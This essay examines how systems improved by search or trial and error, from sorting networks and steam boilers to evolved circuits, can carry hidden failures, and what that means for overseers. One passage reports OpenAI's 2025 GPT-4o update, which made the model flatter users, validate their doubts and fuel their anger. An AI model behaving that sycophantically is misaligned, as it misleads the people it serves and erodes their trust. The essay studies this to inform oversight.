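# Improving systems without understanding them, and what this means for oversight

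## What does it mean to improve a system without understanding it?

People improve a system without understanding it when they change it, measure whether the change helped, and keep the change because the measurement came out well, without knowing why. Builders of steam boilers worked this way, and drug companies still sell compounds whose mechanism nobody knows. It is close to normal practice in machine learning, where a developer tries a different setting and keeps it if the model does better on a test. Often this does no harm, but the change may have caused problems that the test did not cover. This concerns overseers most, meaning the regulators, customers or safety teams who have to decide whether to trust a system that somebody else improved.

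### Search and design

Search here means a loop in which a person or program produces many candidates, scores each one, keeps the best, and starts again from there. The score is a measurement, such as running time or the share of test questions a model gets right, that stands in for what people really want. The loop doesn't require anyone to know why the best candidate scored highest. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* takes its title from the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase for the general idea. Campbell applied it to the growth of knowledge, though it describes Darwinian evolution just as well.

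Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* contrasts this loop with the way people build bridges or web apps. Flint says design alternates between construction and factorization. In construction, the builder puts existing materials together until something works. In factorization, the builder rearranges the result into parts that a person can describe simply and accurately. Flint calls such a description a "helpful story", and a part together with its story an "abstraction layer". A story is accurate in this sense if someone can treat the part as though it really were that simple without being harmed or surprised. For example, a programmer who stores data in the Postgres database thinks about rows and tables, and never about where the bits are in memory. Stories can also nest, so that a car has one, its engine has another, and each part of the engine has its own.

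Search builds a system without dividing it into parts that can be understood separately. Neural network training is a search that uses gradients. The training program computes the score, works out which direction of small change to the network's internal numbers would raise it fastest, moves them a little that way, and repeats. Designers reject many arrangements that would work because nobody could explain them simply, but a search that selects by score alone doesn't rule these out. Since most possible programs and neural networks are tangled, such a search will nearly always pick a tangled one.

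The contrast is less clean than this suggests, since designers also try things to see what happens. In notes kept while writing a small script, Flint described a remote service that kept refusing a request with an error code that normally signals a login problem. Changing the login did not help. Flint then tried different project names and found that the service returned the same code for any project that did not exist yet. This trial and error gave Flint a corrected explanation of the service's behavior, whereas a search loop would have recorded a failed attempt and moved on. Whether experiments improve someone's understanding of the system seems a better dividing line than whether anyone experiments.

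### A program that sorts numbers

Flint's example is a person who has never heard of sorting algorithms and needs a program to sort lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one wrong output would cause deaths. The person can write the program by hand in Python or train a neural network. Conditions for training are nearly ideal because the right answer is never in doubt, unlimited examples are easy to generate, and the person knows exactly what sort of input to expect. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not deploy it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and passing them doesn't guarantee correct output beyond those limits. Flint would instead follow numbers through the network layer by layer and write fragments of pseudocode for each piece, which amounts to writing, after the fact, the explanation that a well-made Python program comes with.

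In 2020 this was a thought experiment. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a real experiment very close to it. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Each network had two attention layers, the stages where a transformer combines information from different places in its input. The networks started from different random weights, and all reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then deleted the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks sorted exactly as well as before, while the accuracy of the others fell to roughly zero.

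So training had produced two different algorithms with the same score. The networks that relied on both layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. The ones that relied on a single layer failed on longer lists and on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order. The researchers attribute these failures to the spacing between numbers. In a random list of 16 numbers between 1 and 128, neighbors in the sorted order are about eight apart on average, so tightly packed lists almost never came up in training. Longer lists draw from the same range, so their numbers are closer together, and in a list of all 128 numbers every gap is exactly one.

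This is a hidden failure, meaning a fault that did not show in the evaluation used to accept a change but appears under other conditions. Engineers have long used the term. IADC Lexicon's *Hidden Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, gathers definitions from several standards, all describing failures that are not immediately evident to operators. A special test may reveal the fault. Otherwise, people discover it when they need the equipment, such as a backup generator. In that usage, a part has typically broken without anyone noticing, whereas the sorting networks already had their fault when they passed the evaluation.

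The usual protection is a held-out test, one that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate. It guards against overfitting, where a candidate does well on the tests used for selection but worse on held-out ones. The sorting networks had not overfitted in this sense. Nearly every list in their training was new, and a held-out test on fresh lists of 16 random numbers would have given the same perfect score. To find the fault, someone has to think of a different kind of test, with longer lists or numbers that are closer together.

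### Three things a person can fail to know

"We don't understand it" can mean that nobody knows why a change helped, how the finished system works, or what the system will do in new conditions. Philosophers of machine learning make related distinctions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of the training process from the opacity of the finished model's predictions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists several others, including Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it learns. For oversight, behavior in new conditions should be a separate category. Each of these three gaps in understanding can occur without the others, as examples from sorting show.

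The first example is a change to Java's sorting code that made it faster for reasons nobody knew. Quicksort, a standard sorting method since the 1960s, picks one element of a list as a "pivot", splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeats on each part. In 2009 Vladimir Yaroslavskiy, then an unknown developer, released a version with two pivots that came out of experiments in his free time and was clearly faster than the one in Java. Oracle made it the default in Java 7 after extensive performance tests, according to *Average Case Analysis of Java 7's Dual Pivot Quicksort* (2013), although several theoretical studies had found two pivots unpromising. The code fits on a page, and anyone can check that it sorts. But it should have been slower by the usual measure, the number of comparisons. *Why Is Dual-Pivot Quicksort Fast?* (Wild, 2015) puts the average at about 1.70 *n* ln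 *n* comparisons for a list of *n* elements, against 1.57 *n* ln *n* for the version it replaced.

Wild, Nebel and Martínez (2014), in *Analysis of Pivot Sampling in Dual-Pivot Quicksort*, convincingly explain the observed 10 percent speedup by memory traffic. Processors have sped up faster than memory, and the new version scans fewer elements, about 1.40 *n* ln *n* compared with 1.57 *n* ln *n*, which roughly fits the speedup. Wild adds that the researchers who had dismissed two pivots were right about the computers of their day. The explanation also lets us predict that the new version would lose its advantage if memory caught up, though it would still sort correctly. Oracle could not have predicted that loss from any benchmark run in 2009.

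People can know why a change improved a system without knowing how the finished system works. A sorting network (no relation to neural networks) is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Researchers use search programs to evolve networks that need fewer steps. If the program removes a comparator and the network still sorts, the network is better because it has less to do. It can still be unclear why that particular arrangement of comparators sorts at all. But researchers can verify that it does, because, as *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) explains, a network that sorts every pattern of zeros and ones sorts everything. If a network put a larger number ahead of a smaller one, we could replace the larger number and everything above it in the original list with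 ones, and the rest with zeros. The comparators would treat the new list the same way, so a one would come out ahead of a zero, and the test would have caught the error. For the 28-input networks in *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025), that means testing about 268 million patterns instead of some 3 × 10^29 orderings. Testing from the outside is therefore good enough where the tests can cover every case, although Flint holds that it is good enough only for simple artifacts.

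Programmers can understand a program and still be surprised by what it does. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. In *Extra, Extra*, a post written at Google, Bloch (2006) warned that nearly all versions of mergesort and binary search were broken, including a binary search Bloch had written for Java's library. To find the middle of a list, these programs add the lowest and highest positions and divide by two. On lists of about a billion elements, the sum can exceed the largest whole number the variable can hold, wrap around to a negative value and crash the program. Jon Bentley had tested a version of binary search and proved it correct in a well-known textbook. The bug lasted two decades because lists that long seemed unimaginable in the 1980s.

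"Take the average of the two positions" was a simple explanation, but it was false of the machine's arithmetic, so one could object that nobody really understood the program. The objection is fair, but a standard that strict would disqualify a lot of respectable design. It also suggests that hand-written code deserves somewhat less trust than Flint gives it.

With large AI models, these three gaps in understanding usually occur together, which may be why people treat them as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it is often difficult, even for developers, to predict how and why general-purpose models gain capabilities and behave as they do. But the gaps have different remedies. To find out where a gain came from, a developer can run an ablation, which removes one part of a change to see how much of the gain is lost. Interpretability research studies how a trained network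 computes its outputs. Neither replaces testing the system in new conditions.

### How blind is a search?

People seldom improve a system with no understanding at all. They decide what the search may vary, what counts as a good score, and where it starts. The search for 28-input sorting networks would have been hopeless without such choices, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The researchers looked only at layouts with mirror symmetry and used mathematical arguments to discard redundant openings. They understood those restrictions well, whether or not they could explain the winning network. There is a similar dispute in the psychology of creativity, where Dean Keith Simonton took up Campbell's idea. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) objects that expertise steers what a creator tries,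 so the variations are biased and not random.

Small changes to a network's starting weights can determine which algorithm it learns. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave both layers of their network starting weights of the same typical size (0.01), 26 percent of 100 training runs ended in the two-layer algorithm, the one that works on long lists. Raising the second layer's starting size to 0.013 increased this to 100 percent, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. A developer who knew this could pick the better algorithm without using the score.

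But it would have been hard to guess. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the one-layer networks did better on long inputs. A rule of preferring the simpler solution would therefore have helped on one task and hurt on the other.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) describes using answers before anyone knows why they are right as a way of taking on debt. Doing so can be well worth it, and sometimes the explanation comes later. Aspirin, for example, went on sale about a century before anyone could explain how it worked. But until people understand why an answer is right, it is hard for them to notice when it has stopped being right, or when someone is manipulating the system that gives it.

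The gated linear unit, now a standard component of large language models, is an example from machine learning. Noam Shazeer showed in 2020 that it improved these models, but offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) gives a partial explanation. The older component approximates a curve with straight pieces, while the gated unit multiplies two straight-line functions together, so its pieces can bend. On a smooth one-dimensional curve, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error to about a quarter with the older component and to about an eighth with the gated unit. The gated unit's error fell faster on six of seven test problems, with no difference on the seventh, a set of California housing data. Queiruga acknowledges that this effect may not dominate in large models, so the reason the unit works there is still partly unknown.

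Zittrain warns that unexplained answers become harder to rely on when several systems interact. This can happen even when the systems are very simple. Two booksellers on Amazon once let software set their prices. One program charged 99.83 percent of the rival's price, and the other charged 127.059 percent of the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent each round, until a book on the genetics of flies was on offer for more than $1.7 million. With ten separate changes, there are 45 pairs that might interact and over a thousand possible combinations, far more than anyone normally tests. Without an explanation of the parts, it is hard to know which combinations to test.

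Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of April 25, 2025 that made the GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them. The changes in this update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

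The company could explain reasonably well what each ingredient of that update was for, and Bentley could explain his binary search line by line. So it is not obvious that explanation adds as much safety as one would like to think. Are gains found by search really less safe than gains people can explain? And when a developer has no explanation, what can an overseer do besides taking the system on faith or rejecting it?

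## How far has trial and error carried engineering, and at what cost?

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a laboratory test of whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it. The device was a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and it rolled about a meter down a sloping track. French university students positioned the weights to try to get the wheel to the bottom as fast as possible. Each student had five tries, and the next student was shown the last two arrangements and their speeds. There were fourteen chains of five students, so each chain had 25 tries.

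On their last try, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 meters per hour. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, so four handovers had closed roughly 70 percent of the gap to the best possible wheel, which would have reached about 154. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Their understanding, at least on this test, did not improve from the first student to the fifth. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, where guessing would give about 3.3.

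The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and where its center of mass starts. The wheel is easier to spin when the weights are close to the hub. Moving the weights on the top and right-hand spokes outward makes it harder to spin but gives it a better start, because its center of mass is then higher and farther forward and falls in the direction of travel. The fastest wheels balance these two effects, and few students worked out both.

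The students did have useful hunches. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which made 20,736 possible wheels, and a chain could try only 25 of them. Students put the center of mass at the hub, or above and to the right of it, much more often than anywhere else. They were doing the work of a search program, and as in most searches, their choices were not random.

Derex's group also ran 14 chains in which students could pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 received one about the center of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

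Inheriting half of the right theory changed what people tried. Students who had read that the weights belong near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, then did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the center of mass. Students who had inherited the other half showed the opposite pattern. The theory may not have misled them directly, since some students in the first set of chains, who had inherited no theory, happened to build only balanced wheels and developed the same lopsided understanding. It seems that people learned from the wheels they built, and that the theory narrowed the range they tried. With only two effects to learn, the loss on one canceled the gain on the other. Derex's group doubted that this would hold for a problem with many dimensions.

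### Did understanding really stay flat?

A group in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's own account of the work, explains that "no difference" was always a wrong answer in the original test. Students who expected the three answers to come up about equally often would have chosen it for about a third of the pairs, and lost those points whatever they knew. The group repeated part of the experiment with two new 24-question tests that left out this option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported that understanding rose along with speed.

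The objection is good, but it may not explain the whole difference. If students gave away a third of their answers in this way, the highest score they could expect would drop from ten to just under seven, and any real improvement would look only a third smaller. But the original result was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. The estimated change from one student to the next had a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to +0.25 points, and a steady gain at the top of that range would add up to a full point by the end of the chain.

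A third run, in Gothenburg, complicates both findings. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) put 90 students in 18 chains of five, also without the "no difference" option. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also graded the students' written theories from 0 to 4, and these scores rose by about 0.4 points per student over the first four places in the chain. Better theories went with faster wheels. The fifth students' theories were worse, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. The researchers concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because students had practiced building wheels but then had to compare pictures of two wheels that somebody else had chosen.

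The flat line for understanding is therefore doubtful, and the experiment does not prove that technology improves while understanding stands still. The results still show that people can improve a device before they can explain it properly. Wheels got faster in all three laboratories, and in the first one the chains that passed on theories did no better than the chains that passed on only wheels and speeds. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 paper on methods, likewise holds that groups can accumulate improvements without accurate causal understanding, provided that people selectively copy successful solutions.

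We still don't know whether the students needed the partial understanding they had. The link that Högberg and colleagues found could mean that people with better ideas built faster wheels, or that people who inherited a fast wheel could use it to work out a better theory.

A winning wheel could easily have a hidden failure, because the experimenters always released it from the same position. If a wheel's center of mass were above and to the right of the hub, a quarter turn to the left before release would move it above and to the left. By the Derex group's account of the physics, the wheel would then turn the wrong way and climb the rails. The students had no reason to try this, since the experiment was only about speed on that one track, but anyone who meant to sell the wheel would have had to test other starting positions.

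### Propellers

Engineers have a more disciplined kind of trial and error called parameter variation. They repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define the device or its operating conditions. The historian Hansen takes this definition from the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*. Ancient Greek military engineers used the method to find the best dimensions for catapults.

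Vincenti's main case was a series of propeller tests at Stanford University. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 in a small wind tunnel they had built on the campus. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA, funded the work. The propellers belonged to families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape. Durand and Lesley also varied the air speed and rotation speed.

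Their main product was a large catalog of measurements rather than a single best propeller. For many years, aircraft engineers used the catalog to look up how each propeller shape performed at the speeds that mattered for a particular engine and airframe, including speeds at which the shape performed badly. A search that keeps only the best candidate discards most of this information. The catalog became even more useful in the 1930s, when pilots could change the blade angle during flight and one propeller had to work well over a wider range of conditions.

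Durand and Lesley had theory to work with. Engineers could already divide a propeller blade into short sections, treat each section as a small wing, and add up the forces. *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory* examined how closely such calculations matched the laboratory results. Designers could not yet rely on the calculations alone, so they also needed measurements.

They also needed theory to apply their measurements to full-size propellers, because they tested models. A propeller's efficiency is *TV*/*P*, the useful power it delivers (thrust *T* times airspeed *V*) divided by the engine power *P*. For a given shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio *V*/(*nD*), where *n* is the number of turns per second and *D* is the diameter. If a model and a full-size propeller of the same shape run at the same ratio, the air meets their blades at the same angles, and their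 efficiencies should be about equal. A designer can therefore use the model's results without knowing exactly how the air flows around either one.

The rule has limits, which engineers looked for by comparing model propellers with full-size ones. For *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926), Lesley measured five full-size propellers on an airplane while Durand oversaw tests on similar models at Stanford. When NACA later flew another set of five, they were consistently less efficient than the model tests had indicated. The engineers put most of the difference down to the tips of the full-size blades, which moved faster than those of the models. The ratio *V*/(*nD*) does not account for tip speed, which matters because air behaves differently as the tips approach the speed of sound. The full-size blades also bent by different amounts, which made accurate comparison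 harder.

The wind tunnel score had a hidden error, and flight tests revealed it before it did much harm. The engineers knew roughly where to look because they knew why the score should carry over from models to airplanes.

### Covering a hot engine

The same method gave NACA its first great public success. Many airplanes of the 1920s had radial engines, with cylinders in a ring around the shaft, sticking out into the air to keep cool. The cylinders caused a lot of drag. Experts assumed that covering them would reduce the drag but overheat the engine. At an industry conference in 1926, somebody asked how far a cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders before cooling suffered too much.

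Fred Weick, who ran the tests at NACA's Langley laboratory, deliberately went beyond the range that seemed sensible. His team planned to test ten arrangements, from no cowling to one that enclosed the whole engine, which nobody had thought worth considering. They adjusted each cowling until the engine stayed about as cool as an uncovered one, then measured the drag. At first some cylinders ran much too hot under the complete cowling. After the team changed the openings and added internal plates to guide the air, the engine cooled satisfactorily, and the cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one. The new cowling increased a Curtiss Hawk biplane's speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

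A designer who trusted the accepted explanation would have skipped this option, much as students with an incomplete theory skipped whole families of wheels. Finding such options is an advantage of testing widely and explaining later, an approach Hansen describes as "seeking effects now and saving causes for later".

Putting off the question of why the cowling worked had a drawback, though a tolerable one. The cowling's performance depended a good deal on the shape of the airplane behind it. If Langley had tested a Bellanca or a Stinson instead, the results would not have been nearly so good. Every combination of engine and airplane needed its own version, but aviation journalists wrote about the cowling as though it were a magic shape that would suit any airplane. Manufacturers generally knew better, but someone who had seen only the headline speeds would not have.

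After a large early gain, trial and error produced little more until engineers understood the cowlings better. A new series of experiments on cowlings and cooling began in 1931 and had reached an impasse by 1934. The laboratory then took a more analytical approach and began asking why the cowlings worked, and by the beginning of the Second World War engineers largely understood them. Mistakes also did little harm, because when a cowling overheated the engine, it did so in a wind tunnel where people were measuring the temperature.

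### High-pressure steam

Builders of steam engines did much of their testing on the public. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, describes this in her 1990s essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England produced high-pressure engines, and steamboats were the first to use them widely. Boilers burst, and passengers and crew died from scalding, flying iron and drowning. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

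Engineers quickly learned a lot about heat, how steam acts in a cylinder, and the strength of engine parts. They knew much less about how pressure builds up in a boiler, what corrosion does to it, or why boilers explode. Better engines therefore made the whole machine more dangerous, because they put more strain on the boiler, the part people understood least.

Engineers added a safety valve, meant to release steam at a dangerous pressure, and a soft lead plug, meant to melt if the boiler got too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson's explanation is that the designers of these devices did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler. This could matter when a boiler corrodes, because a valve that opens at a fixed pressure does not help once rust has thinned the metal so much that it gives way at a lower pressure. Such a boiler could burst even if it had passed a test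 when new and its valve still worked perfectly.

A good record didn't prove much either. When Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat a bill on steamboat boilers, he remarked that he had traveled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. Most trips ended safely, so most passengers could have given the same testimony, including those who later died in accidents.

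The accidents eventually prompted research. The Franklin Institute, founded in Philadelphia in 1824 to study the mechanical arts, spent six years investigating boiler explosions. The US government paid for the apparatus with its first grant for technological research. In its reports, the Institute exposed errors in popular theories, such as the idea that water turned into explosive hydrogen on hot iron. It also gave guidelines for building safer boilers and urged Congress to pass a law with standards for engineers.

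Congress passed an effective steamboat safety law only in 1852, after further disasters had killed hundreds. The law created the first US agency to regulate private business, and accidents fell.

### How much of the harm came from ignorance?

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson uses the boilers to illustrate a general pattern. Whenever a technology has run ahead of the science behind it, she argues, accidents have become more common and stayed so until knowledge caught up. Her own history of the boilers only partly supports this claim, because ignorance was one of four problems present at once. People did not know why boilers exploded. Many boilers were badly made, from poor materials and by mechanics with little training. Owners and operators could make money by overriding the safety devices to get more work out of the engine. And for decades no effective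 law required them to do otherwise.

The failure of the valves and plugs is the best evidence that ignorance mattered, but ignorance was not the only cause of that failure. Designers had assumed that sensible, competent people would run the engines, but the operators often had little training and good reason to interfere with the valve. We cannot tell from the totals how many of the 2,562 died because a sound valve did not protect them and how many died because someone had disabled the valve.

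The 1852 law reduced steamboat accidents before engineers understood the dynamics of steam generation, which by Leveson's account happened only well after the middle of the century. By then the country had the Franklin Institute's experimental results, some practical guidelines, and, for the first time, an agency with the power to enforce standards. These apparently helped a great deal, even though engineers were still far from a full theory of boilers.

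Changing the incentives without requiring inspection did not work. Before 1852, both Britain and the United States had passed laws that made owners compensate the families of passengers who died through neglect. The laws set no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, in the belief that the owners' self-interest would ensure safety. Explosions continued as before. It is unclear whether the payments were too small or too hard to win, or whether owners who wanted safe boilers still could not tell which ones were safe.

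Two comparisons best isolate the effect of rules. The 1852 law covered steamboats but not locomotives or boilers on land. American engineers knew the same things about all three, yet accidents continued where the law did not apply. The second comparison is with Britain, which began to enforce high standards of manufacture and operation in the later nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had a little over twice as many people, so its death rate per person was more than ten times Britain's. Deaths per boiler would be a fairer measure, and America may have had more boilers for its population, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

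By 1905 any American engineer could read what British engineers had read, but boilers of all kinds still killed 383 Americans that year, nearly five times the average annual toll from steamboat explosions before 1848. There were far more boilers by then, but the deaths suggest that explaining a technology isn't enough to make it safe. Knowing why boilers exploded made good rules possible, but people still had to adopt and enforce them. Insurers and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually did much of that work, through insurance that required careful manufacture and through uniform boiler codes.

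Rules had drawbacks as well. Britain also regulated high-voltage electricity strictly, and critics blamed the regulations for its slow spread there. One complaint was that the minimum standard for insulation was unnecessarily high. British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that accidents in America were so common that they were part of the system.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

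Boilers burst because engineers knew too little about them. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 even though its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on the theory of suspension bridges. The theory was correct about what it covered, but it left out how a moving bridge and moving air affect each other.

In a suspension bridge, cables hold up the deck, and girders or trusses limit how much it bends under traffic. An older method calculated the bending at each point as *M* = *M*₀ − *hy*. *M*₀ is the bending that the load would cause in a simple beam, *h* is the extra horizontal pull that the load puts on the cable, and *y* is how far the cable hangs below the tower tops at that point. Moisseiff used the newer deflection theory, which also subtracts (*H* + *h*)*v*, where *H* is the pull that the bridge's own weight puts on the cable and *v* is how far the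 deck sinks under the load. As the deck sinks, the tight cable resists more, which relieves the girders.

The new term described a real effect, and engineers who left it out had used more steel than traffic required. Since the cable's pull grows with the length and weight of a span, the theory implied that long bridges could have surprisingly slender decks. Moisseiff and a colleague had also extended it to steady side winds. State engineers had planned trusses 25 feet deep for the Tacoma bridge. Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders eight feet deep, which were cheaper and, many people thought, better looking. The main span was 2,800 feet long, or 350 times the depth of its girders. The ratio was 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier.

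The formula has no term for motion. A designer can calculate how far a steady wind will push a bridge sideways. But when the deck twists, the wind meets it at a different angle and exerts a different force. If that force pushes the deck the way it is already moving, the wind adds energy with each twist. Below a certain wind speed, friction in the structure removes more energy than the wind adds and the twisting dies away, but above that speed the twisting grows.

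The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved up and down in the wind even before the bridge opened in July 1940, and drivers came to enjoy the ride. On November 7, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, the deck began to twist violently, and the center span broke up about an hour later. The only death was that of a dog in an abandoned car. Federal investigators found that the bridge had been strong enough for all the static forces that designers normally considered, including those from wind.

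An explanation introduced this hidden failure. Moisseiff correctly explained why shallower girders would carry the load, which made it reasonable to remove stiffness that seemed to have no purpose. Older engineers had often added stiffness because they knew of bridges that wind had destroyed, such as the one at Wheeling on the Ohio River, which was twisted apart in a storm in 1854. They could not have calculated how much stiffness they needed, but their rule of thumb guarded against a danger that the better theory left out.

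We can't judge from one bridge how often good explanations mislead people, and most bridges designed with the deflection theory stood up well. But the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York, which opened in 1939 with similar solid girders, also moved in the wind, and engineers later stiffened it with trusses.

Testing nearly saved the Tacoma bridge. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, had been studying scale models of it, and a few days before the collapse he proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved panels to ease the flow of air. The bridge fell before either could be done. For the replacement, which opened in 1950, the designers used open trusses 33 feet deep and relied on Farquharson's wind-tunnel tests to check that the deck would stay steady. They had no complete theory of why the first bridge had collapsed in 1940.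 In 1991, engineers were still correcting physics textbooks that blamed the collapse on simple resonance.

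## What do evolutionary design methods find, and what do they hide?

Farquharson used a wind tunnel to test bridges that people had designed. In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer program also produces the designs. Some of the resulting devices work very well, in ways their makers never thought of. Many are small enough for researchers to take apart and find out what they depended on, which makes them good evidence about hidden failures.

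### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The program starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. Each candidate is a string of symbols that specifies a complete design. The program builds or simulates every candidate, tests it and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then selects parents, giving candidates with higher scores a better chance. It makes children by recombination, joining the first part of one parent's string to the last part of another's, and by mutation, changing a few symbols at random. The children become the new population, and the cycle can repeat for thousands of generations.

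People still have to decide beforehand how to score the results. This is often harder than they expect, as the field's most famous experiment shows.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes the experiment. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can quickly change by rewriting the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the 64-by-64 grid.

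The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal takes a few billionths of a second to pass through a cell, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought a hundred cells this fast could not do the job without a clock or timing components.

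Describing the corner of the chip took 1,800 bits, so it had roughly 10^542 possible settings. The program began with 50 random settings. It loaded each onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage. The score was (1/10)|*k*₁*A* − *k*₂*B*|, where *A* is the total reading for the five bursts of the low tone, *B* is the total for the five bursts of the high tone, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants less than 1 percent apart.

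That small difference between the constants was essential. The instrument responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with equal constants a circuit that merely passed its input to its output scored a little above zero, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until such a circuit scored zero. An earlier version of the score had failed because it recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it.

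To make each new generation, the program copied the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 others, flipping 2.7 bits per child on average. The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output had begun to differ clearly between the tones, though the waveforms were very strange. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

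The final circuit did more than the score required. It gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below about 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around the two test tones.

### Cells that were not connected to anything

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and tested the circuit again, keeping the cell fixed if nothing got worse. Only 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing most of them did slight harm, such as causing an occasional stray pulse, but fixing one badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

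Chip designers normally rule out such effects. Logic cells are amplifiers, and the rules of digital design keep them fully on or fully off nearly all the time so that people can think in ones and zeros. In Thompson's description of conventional design, which is close to Flint's account of factorization, engineers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The evolutionary program had no such rules, so any physical property of the chip that raised the score could become part of the circuit. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong.

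The circuit also depended on temperature. During the run the chip stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb. In both cases the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit could keep time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

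When Thompson moved the evolved circuit to another part of the same chip in 1996, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type. People often say that the circuit worked on one chip and nowhere else, which overstates the losses Thompson measured, though a 7 percent loss may still be unacceptable to an engineer who needs a steady output.

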